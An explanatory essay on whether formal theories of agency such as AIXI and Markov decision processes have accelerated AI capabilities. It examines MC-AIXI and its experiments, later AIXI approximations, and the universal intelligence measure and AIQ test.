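# Have formal theories of agency accelerated AI capabilities? The historical evidence

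## What formal theories of agency are, and how their influence can be shown

A formal theory of agency is a mathematical account of how an agent should learn, predict and choose actions to reach a goal. The best-known example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Another is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself. AI capabilities are what AI systems can do, as shown by their performance on tasks. Whether formal theories of agency have sped up the growth of these capabilities depends a good deal on what counts as influence.

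### The agent and its environment

AIXI and most practical work on learning agents model an agent in the same way. At each step the agent performs an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which may mean giving some up now. Reinforcement learning means training an agent to choose actions that bring it more reward over time. The agent isn't told which action was right, so it has to find out by trying.

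Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this with a can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of their standard textbook on the field. The robot's battery is either high or low. The robot can search for empty cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its charger. Each can gives a reward of 1, and a flat battery gives a reward of −3, because someone has to rescue the robot. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Returning to the charger gives no immediate reward, but it leads to a full battery, which has high value.

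The robot's task is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. How the battery ran low does not affect what happens next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that matters for the future. Given such a state and the probabilities of each action's outcomes, one can find the best policy with equations that date back to Richard Bellman in the 1950s. For each action, one adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. The best value of the state is the largest of these sums.

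Real agents seldom have either. A camera image does not show what is behind a door, and the agent is usually trying to learn the probabilities.

### AIXI's rule for choosing an action

Decision theory already specifies what an agent should do when it knows how its environment behaves, and Hutter did not claim that part as new in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He dropped the assumption that the agent has this knowledge by replacing the single known environment with a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could generate.

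The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964. The Solomonoff prior weights all computable hypotheses, giving a program of length L bits a weight of 2 to the power of minus L. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so a particular 3-bit program has weight 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. Longer programs get less weight, but none gets zero. The prior probability of a string of data is the summed weight of all the programs whose output begins with that string.

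*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) adapts a proof of Hutter's that limits the mixture's total prediction error, which is the expected squared gap between its probabilities and the true ones, summed over the agent's lifetime. This error is at most K × ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true environment. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total error is at most about 693, however long the agent runs.

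AIXI is the agent that predicts with this mixture and picks the action with the highest expected reward. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, the action at step t is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_t + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a program, ℓ(q) for its length in bits, and U for the universal machine that runs it on the agent's actions (the a's). The last sum covers only programs that output exactly the observations and rewards (the o's and r's) the agent has received so far, followed by one imagined continuation. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that contradict the history. The square bracket adds up the rewards in the imagined continuation. The alternating maxima and sums on the left search over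 possible futures. At every future step the agent takes the best action available (the maximum) and averages over the environment's possible responses (the sum). They alternate because the agent will see the response to each action before choosing the next, much as a chess program alternates between its own best move and the opponent's reply.

To see how the parts work together in a toy case, suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5, and that the agent can go left or right.

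| Program | Weight | Predicted reward for left | Predicted reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 3 |

The weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1, so the agent gives the shorter program a probability of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. With one step left, going left scores 1 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/32 = 5/32 and going right scores 0 × 1/8 + 3 × 1/32 = 3/32, so AIXI goes left. If the longer program predicted a reward of 6 for going right, that action would score 6/32 and AIXI would choose it, even though the shorter program is more probable.

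With three steps remaining, the better choice switches from left to right, even at the original reward of 3. Going left every time earns a certain 3 but teaches the agent nothing, because both programs predict the same result. Going right once shows which program is correct. With probability 0.8 the agent gets nothing, goes back to the left and earns 2 from the remaining two steps. With probability 0.2 it gets 3, keeps going right and ends with 9. The expected total is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, which beats 3. Reinforcement learning researchers have long struggled to balance exploring with exploiting what the agent already knows. In AIXI this balance follows from the formula. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that the agent explores only where it expects the information to increase its total reward.

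AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, though another agent may do better in any particular environment. The choice of weights also matters more than Hutter's early work suggested. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls a "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent so sure it will be punished forever for leaving some fixed policy that it may never learn to act well.

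AIXI works from the entire history, so unlike an MDP it needs no compact state. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter notes that one can force the general problem into Bellman's equations by treating each complete history as a state, but he concedes that this is artificial. Because a history only grows, the agent never meets the same state twice, and methods that learn from repeated visits to a state cannot work.

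### Why nobody can run it

Evaluating the last sum in the formula requires knowing which programs reproduce the history, and in general the only way to find out is to run them. Some will run forever without producing the next symbol, but a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print the right symbol on the next one and add its weight to the sum. No procedure can tell in every case which programs will never produce the symbol. This is the halting problem, which *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives as the reason AIXI is incomputable.

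A quantity is limit computable if a procedure that runs for longer and longer eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has done so. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) described AIXI's actions as limit computable, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that by default they are not. One obstacle is ties, as in the toy case with exactly two steps left, where both choices have an expected total of 2. In general, no finite computation can establish that two values are exactly equal. The other obstacle arises with infinite lifetimes, where the usual definition of value assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by changing the definition of value and accepting an agent that comes within a small margin of the best one. They did this because they thought an ideal agent that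 is not even limit computable would be useless as a guide to research.

The repaired version still requires far too much computation to run in practice. Veness and colleagues give the size of the full search as the number of action and percept combinations raised to the power of the number of steps, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. With 4 actions, 10 possible percepts and 10 steps, that is 40 to the power of 10, or about 10 quadrillion branches. Hutter's original paper also described a bounded variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. Its computing time grows as t × 2 to the power of l, and a limit of 100 bits already allows about 10 to the power of 30 programs. Anyone building a working system from AIXI therefore has to replace parts of it with something that needs less computation, or use something from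 it other than the formula.

### What counts as influence

A theory can influence a system if someone derives an algorithm from it and runs that algorithm. The clearest attempt is MC-AIXI, a program of 2009 to 2011 that replaces each part of the formula with a feasible substitute. A theory can also supply a test, if developers build towards a score that it defines. Hutter and his student Shane Legg proposed such a score, the universal intelligence measure. Finally, a theory can convince someone that general AI is possible, and that person then founds, joins or funds a laboratory. This route is the hardest to trace because the eventual code need not resemble the theory. Algorithms can be traced through equations and source code, but a conviction may be recorded only in a thesis or an interview, or not at all. A lack of records is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of influence than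 against influence through algorithms.

Explaining an existing method with a theory does not mean the theory influenced the method, although the two are often confused. Hutter's 2012 survey recommends his theory partly because researchers can use it to regard existing approaches to AI as "effective approximations". That may be a helpful way to see the field, but the approaches already existed. Researchers have since interpreted language models in a similar way. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents a proof that their training approximates the Solomonoff prior, and Genewein and colleagues offer a related argument as partial justification for training large models to predict text. The mathematics is in dispute. According to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), there is no general equivalence between Solomonoff's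 method and the Transformer, the network design behind these models. Even a perfect equivalence would not show that anyone who built a language model had used the theory.

The order of events matters more here than how well the theory fits. The 2025 paper on language models also derived a new rule from its analysis for choosing which worked examples to put in a prompt, which is to prefer those on which the model is least confident. In tests on text classification, the rule beat the usual preference for high-confidence examples, particularly with smaller models. This is a modest case of influence through an algorithm, because the theory came before the method.

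The best evidence dates from the time of the work and shows the theory in use. It includes code, equations that a paper's method depends on, and authors' statements, made on publication, about where an idea came from. In 2010, for example, Veness and colleagues wrote that their agent was "directly inspired by the AIXI theory", printed AIXI's formula on the second page, and matched each half of it to a working algorithm.

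Many citations are much weaker evidence of influence. Authors cite earlier work to place themselves in a tradition, credit colleagues or satisfy a reviewer, and a citation made in an introduction for these reasons shows only that they knew the theory existed. Founders' later recollections are also weak evidence, because people tend to remember the past as leading more directly to the present than it did, and the founder of a successful company or theory has reasons to prefer one origin story over another. A recollection is stronger evidence when a document from the period agrees with it.

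Testimony also carries more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest. Hutter and Legg co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, and few people would have more to gain from claiming that the theory drove progress in AI. Yet the report concedes that modern AI developments are arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory", Hutter's name for the framework around AIXI. The remark is a hedged aside in a long document, and it leaves room for influence on particular systems or people, but it is a reasonable place to start. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine.

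Each case then raises three questions: what the theory supplied, what documents the link, and whether the result would probably have come without the theory. The last is the hardest to answer, because a claim that a theory accelerated AI is a claim about timing. If a team openly takes an idea from a theory when the same idea was about to arrive from somewhere else, the theory influenced the work without speeding it up. Evidence on this point is indirect. It helps to know whether the components already existed outside the theory, and whether groups that ignored the theory reached the same result, and how soon. Even when the documents are good, the answer is a judgement of probability.

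The MDP is a strong case of influence because it gave reinforcement learning a definition of its problem and the quantities that its algorithms estimate. The opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook formalises the field's problem as the optimal control of incompletely known MDPs. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) also named MDPs as the mathematical foundation the two men drew on when it announced their Turing Award. The announcement came long after the work, but the textbook's equations support it.

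Even in this case, it is less clear what would have happened without the formal theory. The ACM traces the start of Barto and Sutton's work in the early 1980s to observations from psychology, and according to their textbook, biological learning systems inspired many of the core algorithms. Researchers would probably have developed some form of trial-and-error learning anyway, perhaps later and with less theory behind it.

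How much this case settles depends on whether an MDP counts as a theory of agency. An MDP models a task, but it does not specify how an agent that does not know the task should learn it. If MDPs count, then formal theories of agency have clearly influenced AI, and there is a fairly good case that they have accelerated it. It is harder to determine whether theories such as AIXI, which prescribe the whole agent, have done so.

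## MC-AIXI: the attempt to build AIXI directly

Before 2010, nobody had run anything close to AIXI except on tiny problems. Jan Poland and Hutter, for instance, had used brute-force search on repeated games in which each player chooses between two moves. In 2010 Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Hutter, William Uther and David Silver built MC-AIXI, an agent that ran on a workstation and learned several simple games without knowing their rules.

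Veness and colleagues replaced the two halves of AIXI's formula, prediction and planning, with adapted versions of existing algorithms. For prediction they used context tree weighting (CTW), which comes from data compression. For planning they used UCT, which was already well known from programs that play Go.

### Predicting with context trees

CTW predicts the next bit by averaging over many models of the recent past. Each model is a prediction suffix tree, which reads the history backwards from the latest bit and stops when it has read enough. One tree might ignore the past entirely. Another might read the last bit and, only if that bit is 0, the one before it. At each stopping point the tree counts which bits have followed. After a zeros and b ones, it gives the next bit this probability of being a 1:

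$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

A stopping point with no data therefore gives 1/2, and one that has seen three 1s and no 0s gives 3.5/4, or 0.875.

Since nobody knows in advance which tree is right, CTW averages over all trees up to a chosen depth. A tree whose shape takes L bits to describe starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus L, just as a program of length L does in the Solomonoff prior. There are 2 trees with at most one bit of memory, 5 with at most two, and 458,330 with at most five. CTW does not have to go through them one by one. It stores a single full tree that contains all the smaller ones, and at each node n above the bottom level it computes

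$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,K_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here K is the probability of the bits seen at a node, based on that node's own counts, and the product is their probability when one more bit of the past is read. At the bottom level, P equals K. At the top, P equals the weighted sum over every tree. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path, so with five bits of memory CTW updates 6 nodes instead of 458,330 trees.

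Suppose the history is 0101010 and the agent considers at most one bit of memory. The first bit serves only as context, which leaves six bits to predict. The tree without memory uses only the counts, three 0s and three 1s, and gives the sequence a probability of 5/1,024. The tree with one bit of memory also uses the fact that a 1 followed every 0 and a 0 followed every 1. It gives the sequence a probability of 25/256, 20 times as high. Both trees started with a weight of 1/2, so the second now has a weight of 20/21. The mixture of the two trees gives a probability of 6/7 that the next bit is a 1.

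To use CTW in an agent, Veness and colleagues wrote actions, observations and rewards as strings of bits. The agent predicts only the observations and rewards. It chooses its actions, so it uses them as context for those predictions. Each bit of an observation or reward has its own context tree, so the agent can treat a bit that indicates a wall differently from one that indicates a ghost.

### Planning with sampled futures

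UCT is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures and exploring the promising branches more often. The original UCT requires the current state of the task as input. Veness and colleagues created ρUCT by replacing the state with the agent's whole history and drawing the simulated observations from the agent's own model.

Each simulation starts at the present and moves down a tree of futures that earlier simulations have built. When it is the agent's turn, ρUCT picks the action with the highest value of

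$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

In the first term, V is the average total reward that past simulations earned after taking action a at history h. Dividing V by m, the number of steps left to plan, and by the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards (β and α) puts it on a fixed scale. In the second term, T counts visits and C sets how strongly the search favors less-tried actions. Suppose C is 1 and 90 of 100 simulations have tried one action, with an average scaled reward of 0.6, while the other 10 have tried a second action, with an average of 0.4. The first action scores about 0.83 and the second about 1.08, so the next simulation tries the second.

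On the environment's turn, the context trees generate an observation and a reward, one bit at a time. When a simulation reaches a new history, it adds a node and plays random actions up to the planning horizon. It then updates the average reward at every node along its path. The agent can stop at any time and take the action with the highest average reward. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge to those of the full search.

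During a simulation, the program updates the context trees with imagined observations as if they were real, because an agent planning several steps ahead must allow for what it will have learned by then. It undoes these updates afterwards in reverse order, which is much faster than rebuilding the trees.

### Why the agent needs random moves

AIXI plans to the end of its life, but MC-AIXI could plan only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the problem. A short horizon removes much of the reason to explore, as the toy case with two programs illustrates.

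Veness and colleagues therefore used the standard trick of making the agent take random actions, with a probability that shrank over time. AIXI doesn't need this because it balances exploring and exploiting automatically. In the team's largest problem, nearly every early move was random, and more than a third still were after 100,000 moves. They listed the need for random exploration as one of the agent's two main limitations.

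### What is left of AIXI

Replacing AIXI's programs with context trees keeps the form of its formula, including the extra weight for simpler models. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a short version of the work, says that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". That seems overstated. A machine that pays out on every thousandth press of a button takes only a few lines of code to describe, so AIXI would give it a fairly high weight. No context tree in these experiments could represent it, because the longest memory was about 96 bits.

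The convergence results cover stationary environments with bounded memory, meaning that the rules don't change over time and the next observation and reward depend only on the last n steps and the current action. If the context trees are deep enough, the total squared prediction error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of steps, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero. The agent's estimate of how much reward any fixed policy will earn also converges.

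An agent that predicts well can still act badly, because it may ruin its prospects while it is still learning. To get a result about actions, Veness and colleagues also assumed that no mistake is irreversible. In such environments, an agent that lives long enough earns close to the best possible average reward. They admitted that the argument connecting this theorem to their program "isn't completely rigorous", because the program's model class is larger than the theorem allows. The theorem also assumes that the agent plans over its whole remaining life, which the program never did. The theorem is therefore a reason to think the design is sensible, but it guarantees little about the agent they ran.

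Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. MC-AIXI approaches a different limit, the best plan for its mixture of context trees, because running more simulations doesn't add any programs to that mixture.

### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and a version of Pacman. In Tiger, for example, the agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. It can open a door or listen for the tiger, which reduces its reward by 1 and gives correct information 85% of the time. Another problem, Kuhn poker, is a two-player game with a three-card deck. The agent first learned while exploring, and the researchers then measured its average reward over 5,000 moves without exploration.

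The table shows what the agent needed to play at or near the best possible level. The last two columns compare its average reward per move with that of a much simpler planner, which used the same learned model and the same number of simulations.

| Problem | Moves of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
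| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The agent learned all eight problems, but some took a lot of training or computing time for such small problems. It needed 5 million moves to learn a poker game with three cards, and more than 10 seconds to choose each move in Tiger.

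MC-AIXI matched or beat two other agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree, from 1996, divides histories into states and splits a state when the histories in it lead to different rewards. Active-LZ combines a predictor from another compression method with dynamic programming. The comparison was reasonably fair but imperfect. U-Tree had no public code, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own version, which was slow enough that some of its results are missing. Active-LZ could not run tic-tac-toe because it has to list every possible observation on each move. The researchers published their code for all three agents.

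The one-step planner doesn't build a tree. It tries each available action, follows it with random moves, and picks the action with the best average. It equalled ρUCT on three problems and came within 0.03 on three more. It fell clearly behind in biased rock-paper-scissors and failed completely at Extended Tiger, where the agent can only hear the tiger while sitting down and must stand up before opening a door. Random moves after listening seldom complete this sequence, so listening never looks worthwhile as a step towards the gold. The score of −0.97 is about what an agent would get if it lost 1 point on every move and never opened a door.

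Veness and colleagues attribute the close results to their choice of problems, in which an accurate model matters more than planning many steps ahead. That is probably right, but it means most of these experiments provide little evidence about the planning half of AIXI. Any success the agent had on them came largely from CTW.

Pacman was the hardest test. The maze has 17 by 17 squares, and the game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent observed the maze only through 16 bits, which described the adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in a straight line from it, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with more experience and more search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. These failures are not very surprising,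 because it planned 4 moves ahead and its 96 bits of memory covered fewer than 4 moves. Nobody knows the best possible score on this version of the game, so it is easier to show that the agent improved than to judge how well it played.

### The gap between 18 bits and an Atari screen

The largest observation in these experiments was 18 bits, for the board in tic-tac-toe. A raw Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels at 7 bits each, or 235,200 bits, about 13,000 times as many.

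A faster computer would not have closed this gap. CTW treats the most recent bits as the most relevant. In a stream of pixels, 96 bits of memory cover fewer than 14 pixels, but the colour of the predicted pixel in the previous frame is 235,200 bits back. With trees deep enough to remember one frame, each Atari frame would take about 55 billion node updates, compared with about 1,300 for each observation and reward in tic-tac-toe, and every simulation has to predict several frames.

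Even with unlimited computing time, the agent would have too little experience to learn from images. A context tree can reach a distant pixel only by splitting on all the bits in between, and each split divides the agent's experience into smaller groups. Soon most groups describe a situation that the agent has met once or never, so their counts are useless. Two screens that differ by one shifted pixel are different contexts, and CTW cannot recognise that they look alike. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. DQN, the DeepMind program that later learned Atari games from the screen, used a neural network to handle the images.

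### POMCP, a planner with a simulator

That same year, Silver and Veness published POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning), a planner for tasks where the agent cannot see the full state. Like ρUCT, it builds a tree of histories and chooses actions by weighing their average reward against how rarely it has tried them. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes POMCP as widely adopted.

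POMCP needs a simulator of its task, which takes a state and an action and returns what happens next. Because the agent doesn't know the true state, POMCP keeps a collection of guesses, called particles. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle and stores each new state with the history that led to it, so when the agent receives a real observation, it already has a set of guesses that fit. MC-AIXI, unlike POMCP, has to learn how its task works from experience. Both papers used a version of Pacman, but Veness and colleagues called theirs "fundamentally different" because their agent did not know the game in advance.

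Other researchers have reproduced POMCP's results fairly well. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) reports a new implementation that finished Battleship with an average of 49.9 moves to spare, compared with 51 for the original at a similar amount of search. With more search the original did better, possibly because Silver and Veness had built more knowledge of the games into it. *Variational Inference for Data-Efficient Model Learning in POMDPs* (2018) replaced POMCP's simulator with a learned model, so the agent learns a model and plans with it, as MC-AIXI does, but with a different kind of predictor.

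This makes POMCP the most widely used algorithm related to MC-AIXI, but it is weak evidence for AIXI's influence. It lacks the mixture of models that distinguishes AIXI from ordinary planning. The dates are too close to tell in which project the idea of searching over histories started. Planning researchers knew long before 2010 that an agent's full history contains everything it knows about a hidden state, so someone would probably have extended UCT this way soon anyway.

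### Later approximations

Between 2012 and 2014 Veness, Marc Bellemare and others extended CTW to larger classes of models, and predictors from the same family later supplied exploration bonuses for Atari agents. Work that built directly on MC-AIXI continued mainly at the Australian National University, where Ng and his colleagues changed which features of the past the trees could use to make predictions.

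MC-AIXI's trees can branch only on whether a recent bit is 0 or 1. The 2010 paper suggested letting them branch on any yes-or-no question about the history. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built an agent that does this, with questions written in formal logic. Its main test was to control a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them. At each step the agent sees a positive test, a negative test or no test for each person, and can vaccinate a group, quarantine a group or do nothing. The researchers generated 1,489 questions, such as whether the observed infection rate exceeds a certain level, and used an algorithm to select those that helped to predict reward.

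The agent learned to end epidemics, while U-Tree and a similar method did not improve at all. Its success depended heavily on which questions it used. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues chose the questions with a standard selection method instead of their own, performance got worse over time. Even with the better questions, they thought the agent's behaviour was optimal in at most one of their settings. In another, it kept vaccinating people who could no longer benefit, because none of its questions covered whether someone had already had two doses.

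In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let the agent receive new models while it was running. Every 4,000 steps it dropped its least successful model and took in another. A human expert was meant to provide the new models, but in the experiments a program did this instead, supplying a growing share of useful questions. On the same epidemic network, the agent improved as better models arrived. The researchers called the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI to date, but conceded that the method shifts "a huge burden of learning to the human expert".

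The epidemic network was probably the largest task that any AIXI approximation had handled by 2026. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) reviews earlier work on approximate universal agents, and the working agent it describes is still MC-AIXI. The network has more than 10^680 possible states, because each person can be in one of four stages of infection. But a full set of test results contains less than 1,800 bits of information, compared with 235,200 for an Atari frame, and the agent's model used only the answers to a few selected questions.

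Researchers have also tried to bring neural networks into the theory. If a network trains on data from many different tasks, its predictions come to resemble those of a mixture over the tasks. Unlike CTW, which computes its mixture exactly, a network is only close on average. Suwandi shows that for some environments that take K bits to describe, the extra prediction error is of the order of 2 to the power of K times the network's error in training, or about a million times when K is 20. The error grows further when the agent takes actions that were rare in training, and a planner tends to seek out futures in which its model is too optimistic. These are worst cases, and a practical network may do much better, but good average prediction does not rule them out.

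*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes a different proposal, Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through every sequence of actions. Under suitable assumptions, it reaches the same value as AIXI. This mathematical result applies to an ideal learner and does not show how well a program of practical size would perform.

### AIXI's share of the credit

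Both of MC-AIXI's main components came from outside the theory of AIXI. Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published CTW in 1995, five years before AIXI. Their version already gave simpler trees more weight, so even the part of the agent that most resembles the Solomonoff prior came from data compression. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT in 2006 for Markov decision processes, using an exploration rule from research on multi-armed bandit problems. Go programmers had shown that UCT worked well in practice before MC-AIXI used it.

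Veness and colleagues took their overall design from AIXI. It predicts with a mixture of models instead of a single best one, plans over histories, and combines prediction and planning in one formula. They also took most of their convergence results from Hutter's earlier proofs. To carry out the design, they had to adapt CTW to an agent's actions and UCT to histories, which produced new algorithms that they openly derived from the theory. MC-AIXI is therefore a very well documented case of a theory having influence through an algorithm.

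It is more doubtful that the theory was necessary, because others had come close without it. In 1997 Nobuo Suematsu, Akira Hayashi and Shigang Li described an agent that learned prediction suffix trees by Bayesian methods and planned with dynamic programming. Their agent used only the most probable tree, whereas MC-AIXI averages over all of them. Bayesian Sparse Sampling, from 2005, had much in common with ρUCT. Without the theory, someone would probably still have combined a mixture of trees with Monte Carlo search within a few years, perhaps with weaker proofs.

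The gain in capability was small in any case. The agent did show that AIXI could inspire practical algorithms, as Veness and his four colleagues had claimed. Twelve years later one of those colleagues, Ng, wrote with Yang-Zhao and Wang that whether anyone can build a good practical approximation of AIXI "remains an open problem". They still expected the theory to lead to useful agents eventually.

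## From a definition of intelligence to tests for general agents

Veness and colleagues used AIXI's formula to design an agent. The theory can also provide a way to measure agents that other people have built, since any agent will earn some amount of reward in the environments over which AIXI averages. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines machine intelligence as that amount.

### The universal intelligence measure

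Legg and Hutter condensed dozens of informal definitions from psychology and AI into one sentence, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments get more weight, as in the Solomonoff prior.

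Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that raises its expected reward in the first from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.0125 to its overall score, about 13 times what it would add by going from 0 to the maximum of 1 in the second.

The measure ranks simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation does better, because most environments have some regularity it can exploit. Planning also helps, as Legg and Hutter show with a playground slide. The agent earns a little reward for resting at the bottom, none for climbing, and more for sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs, because resting earns more on that step, although over the first two steps climbing then sliding earns 1/4 and resting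 earns 3/64. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than the agent with the table, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else.

AIXI gets the highest possible score because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI's equations. AIXI's rank is therefore no evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

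### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language, or reference machine, affects every weight in the formula. Legg and Hutter argue that K is nearly independent of this choice because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to K, and they expect this length to be small for reasonable machines.

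However, K is an exponent in the formula, so a 20-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. The simplest environments dominate the sum, and the machine determines which environments are simple. Bill Hibbard made this objection in 2009. The "dogmatic prior" described earlier is an extreme case, in which an agent could get the top score by following one fixed policy.

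Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accepted that some reference machines cause serious problems. They replied that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score well on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. This does not help much in practice, because they conceded that the choice of machine matters for limited agents, and every agent anyone can run is limited. They also argued that a simple and natural machine would probably give sensible results, which they could check by experiment.

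### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness's test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), does not require computing K, which nobody can do in general. A program's Solomonoff weight is the chance of producing it by coin tosses, so they could sample random programs, run the agent in the environment each one produced, and take the plain average of the agent's rewards.

Legg and Veness chose BF as the reference machine, a tiny programming language with eight symbols for operations such as moving along a tape, adding one to a cell and repeating a loop. They added a ninth that writes a random value. At each step the environment program reads the agent's recent actions and writes two symbols, a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond, including those that never stop. They ran each environment twice, once with its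 rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

They tested six agents. One acted at random, and one tracked the average reward of each action but ignored observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI. For most agents they ran 10,000 samples in each test. After 100,000 steps per environment the agents ranked as expected, with the random agent at the bottom, Q-learning in the middle and MC-AIXI at the top. With less time to learn, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, and they failed to find a version that also did well on short runs.

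AIQ also provided some evidence about planning, which most of MC-AIXI's original problems could not. More simulations per move consistently raised the agent's score. Longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

Legg and Veness varied the BF machine by changing the number of tape symbols, swapping the order of reward and observation, and raising the computing limit, and the results stayed much the same. This is modest support for their reply to Hibbard, because all of these machines were variants of one language, and they themselves called it "one data point". They had also judged the test by whether it ranked agents in the order they already believed was right, so it could give them little new information about which agents were more intelligent.

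Success in random programs also probably tells us little about useful abilities. Nearly 40% of the sampled programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and the shortest produced dull environments. Once programs reached about 30 symbols, the researchers could not understand many of them. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran a related test in small random environments, and people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspected that those environments suited algorithms because their patterns were random, and they considered the test a poor approximation of universal intelligence. But Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms on universal intelligence itself. A developer who wanted an agent to do things people care about had little reason to pursue a higher AIQ.

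### Atari games as a shared test

Veness was at the University of Alberta when he worked on AIQ. He then helped create a far more influential test there, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which turns games for the Atari 2600 console into reinforcement learning problems. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012) wanted varied, interesting environments that someone other than the experimenter had created. Over 500 games existed for the console, all designed to challenge people.

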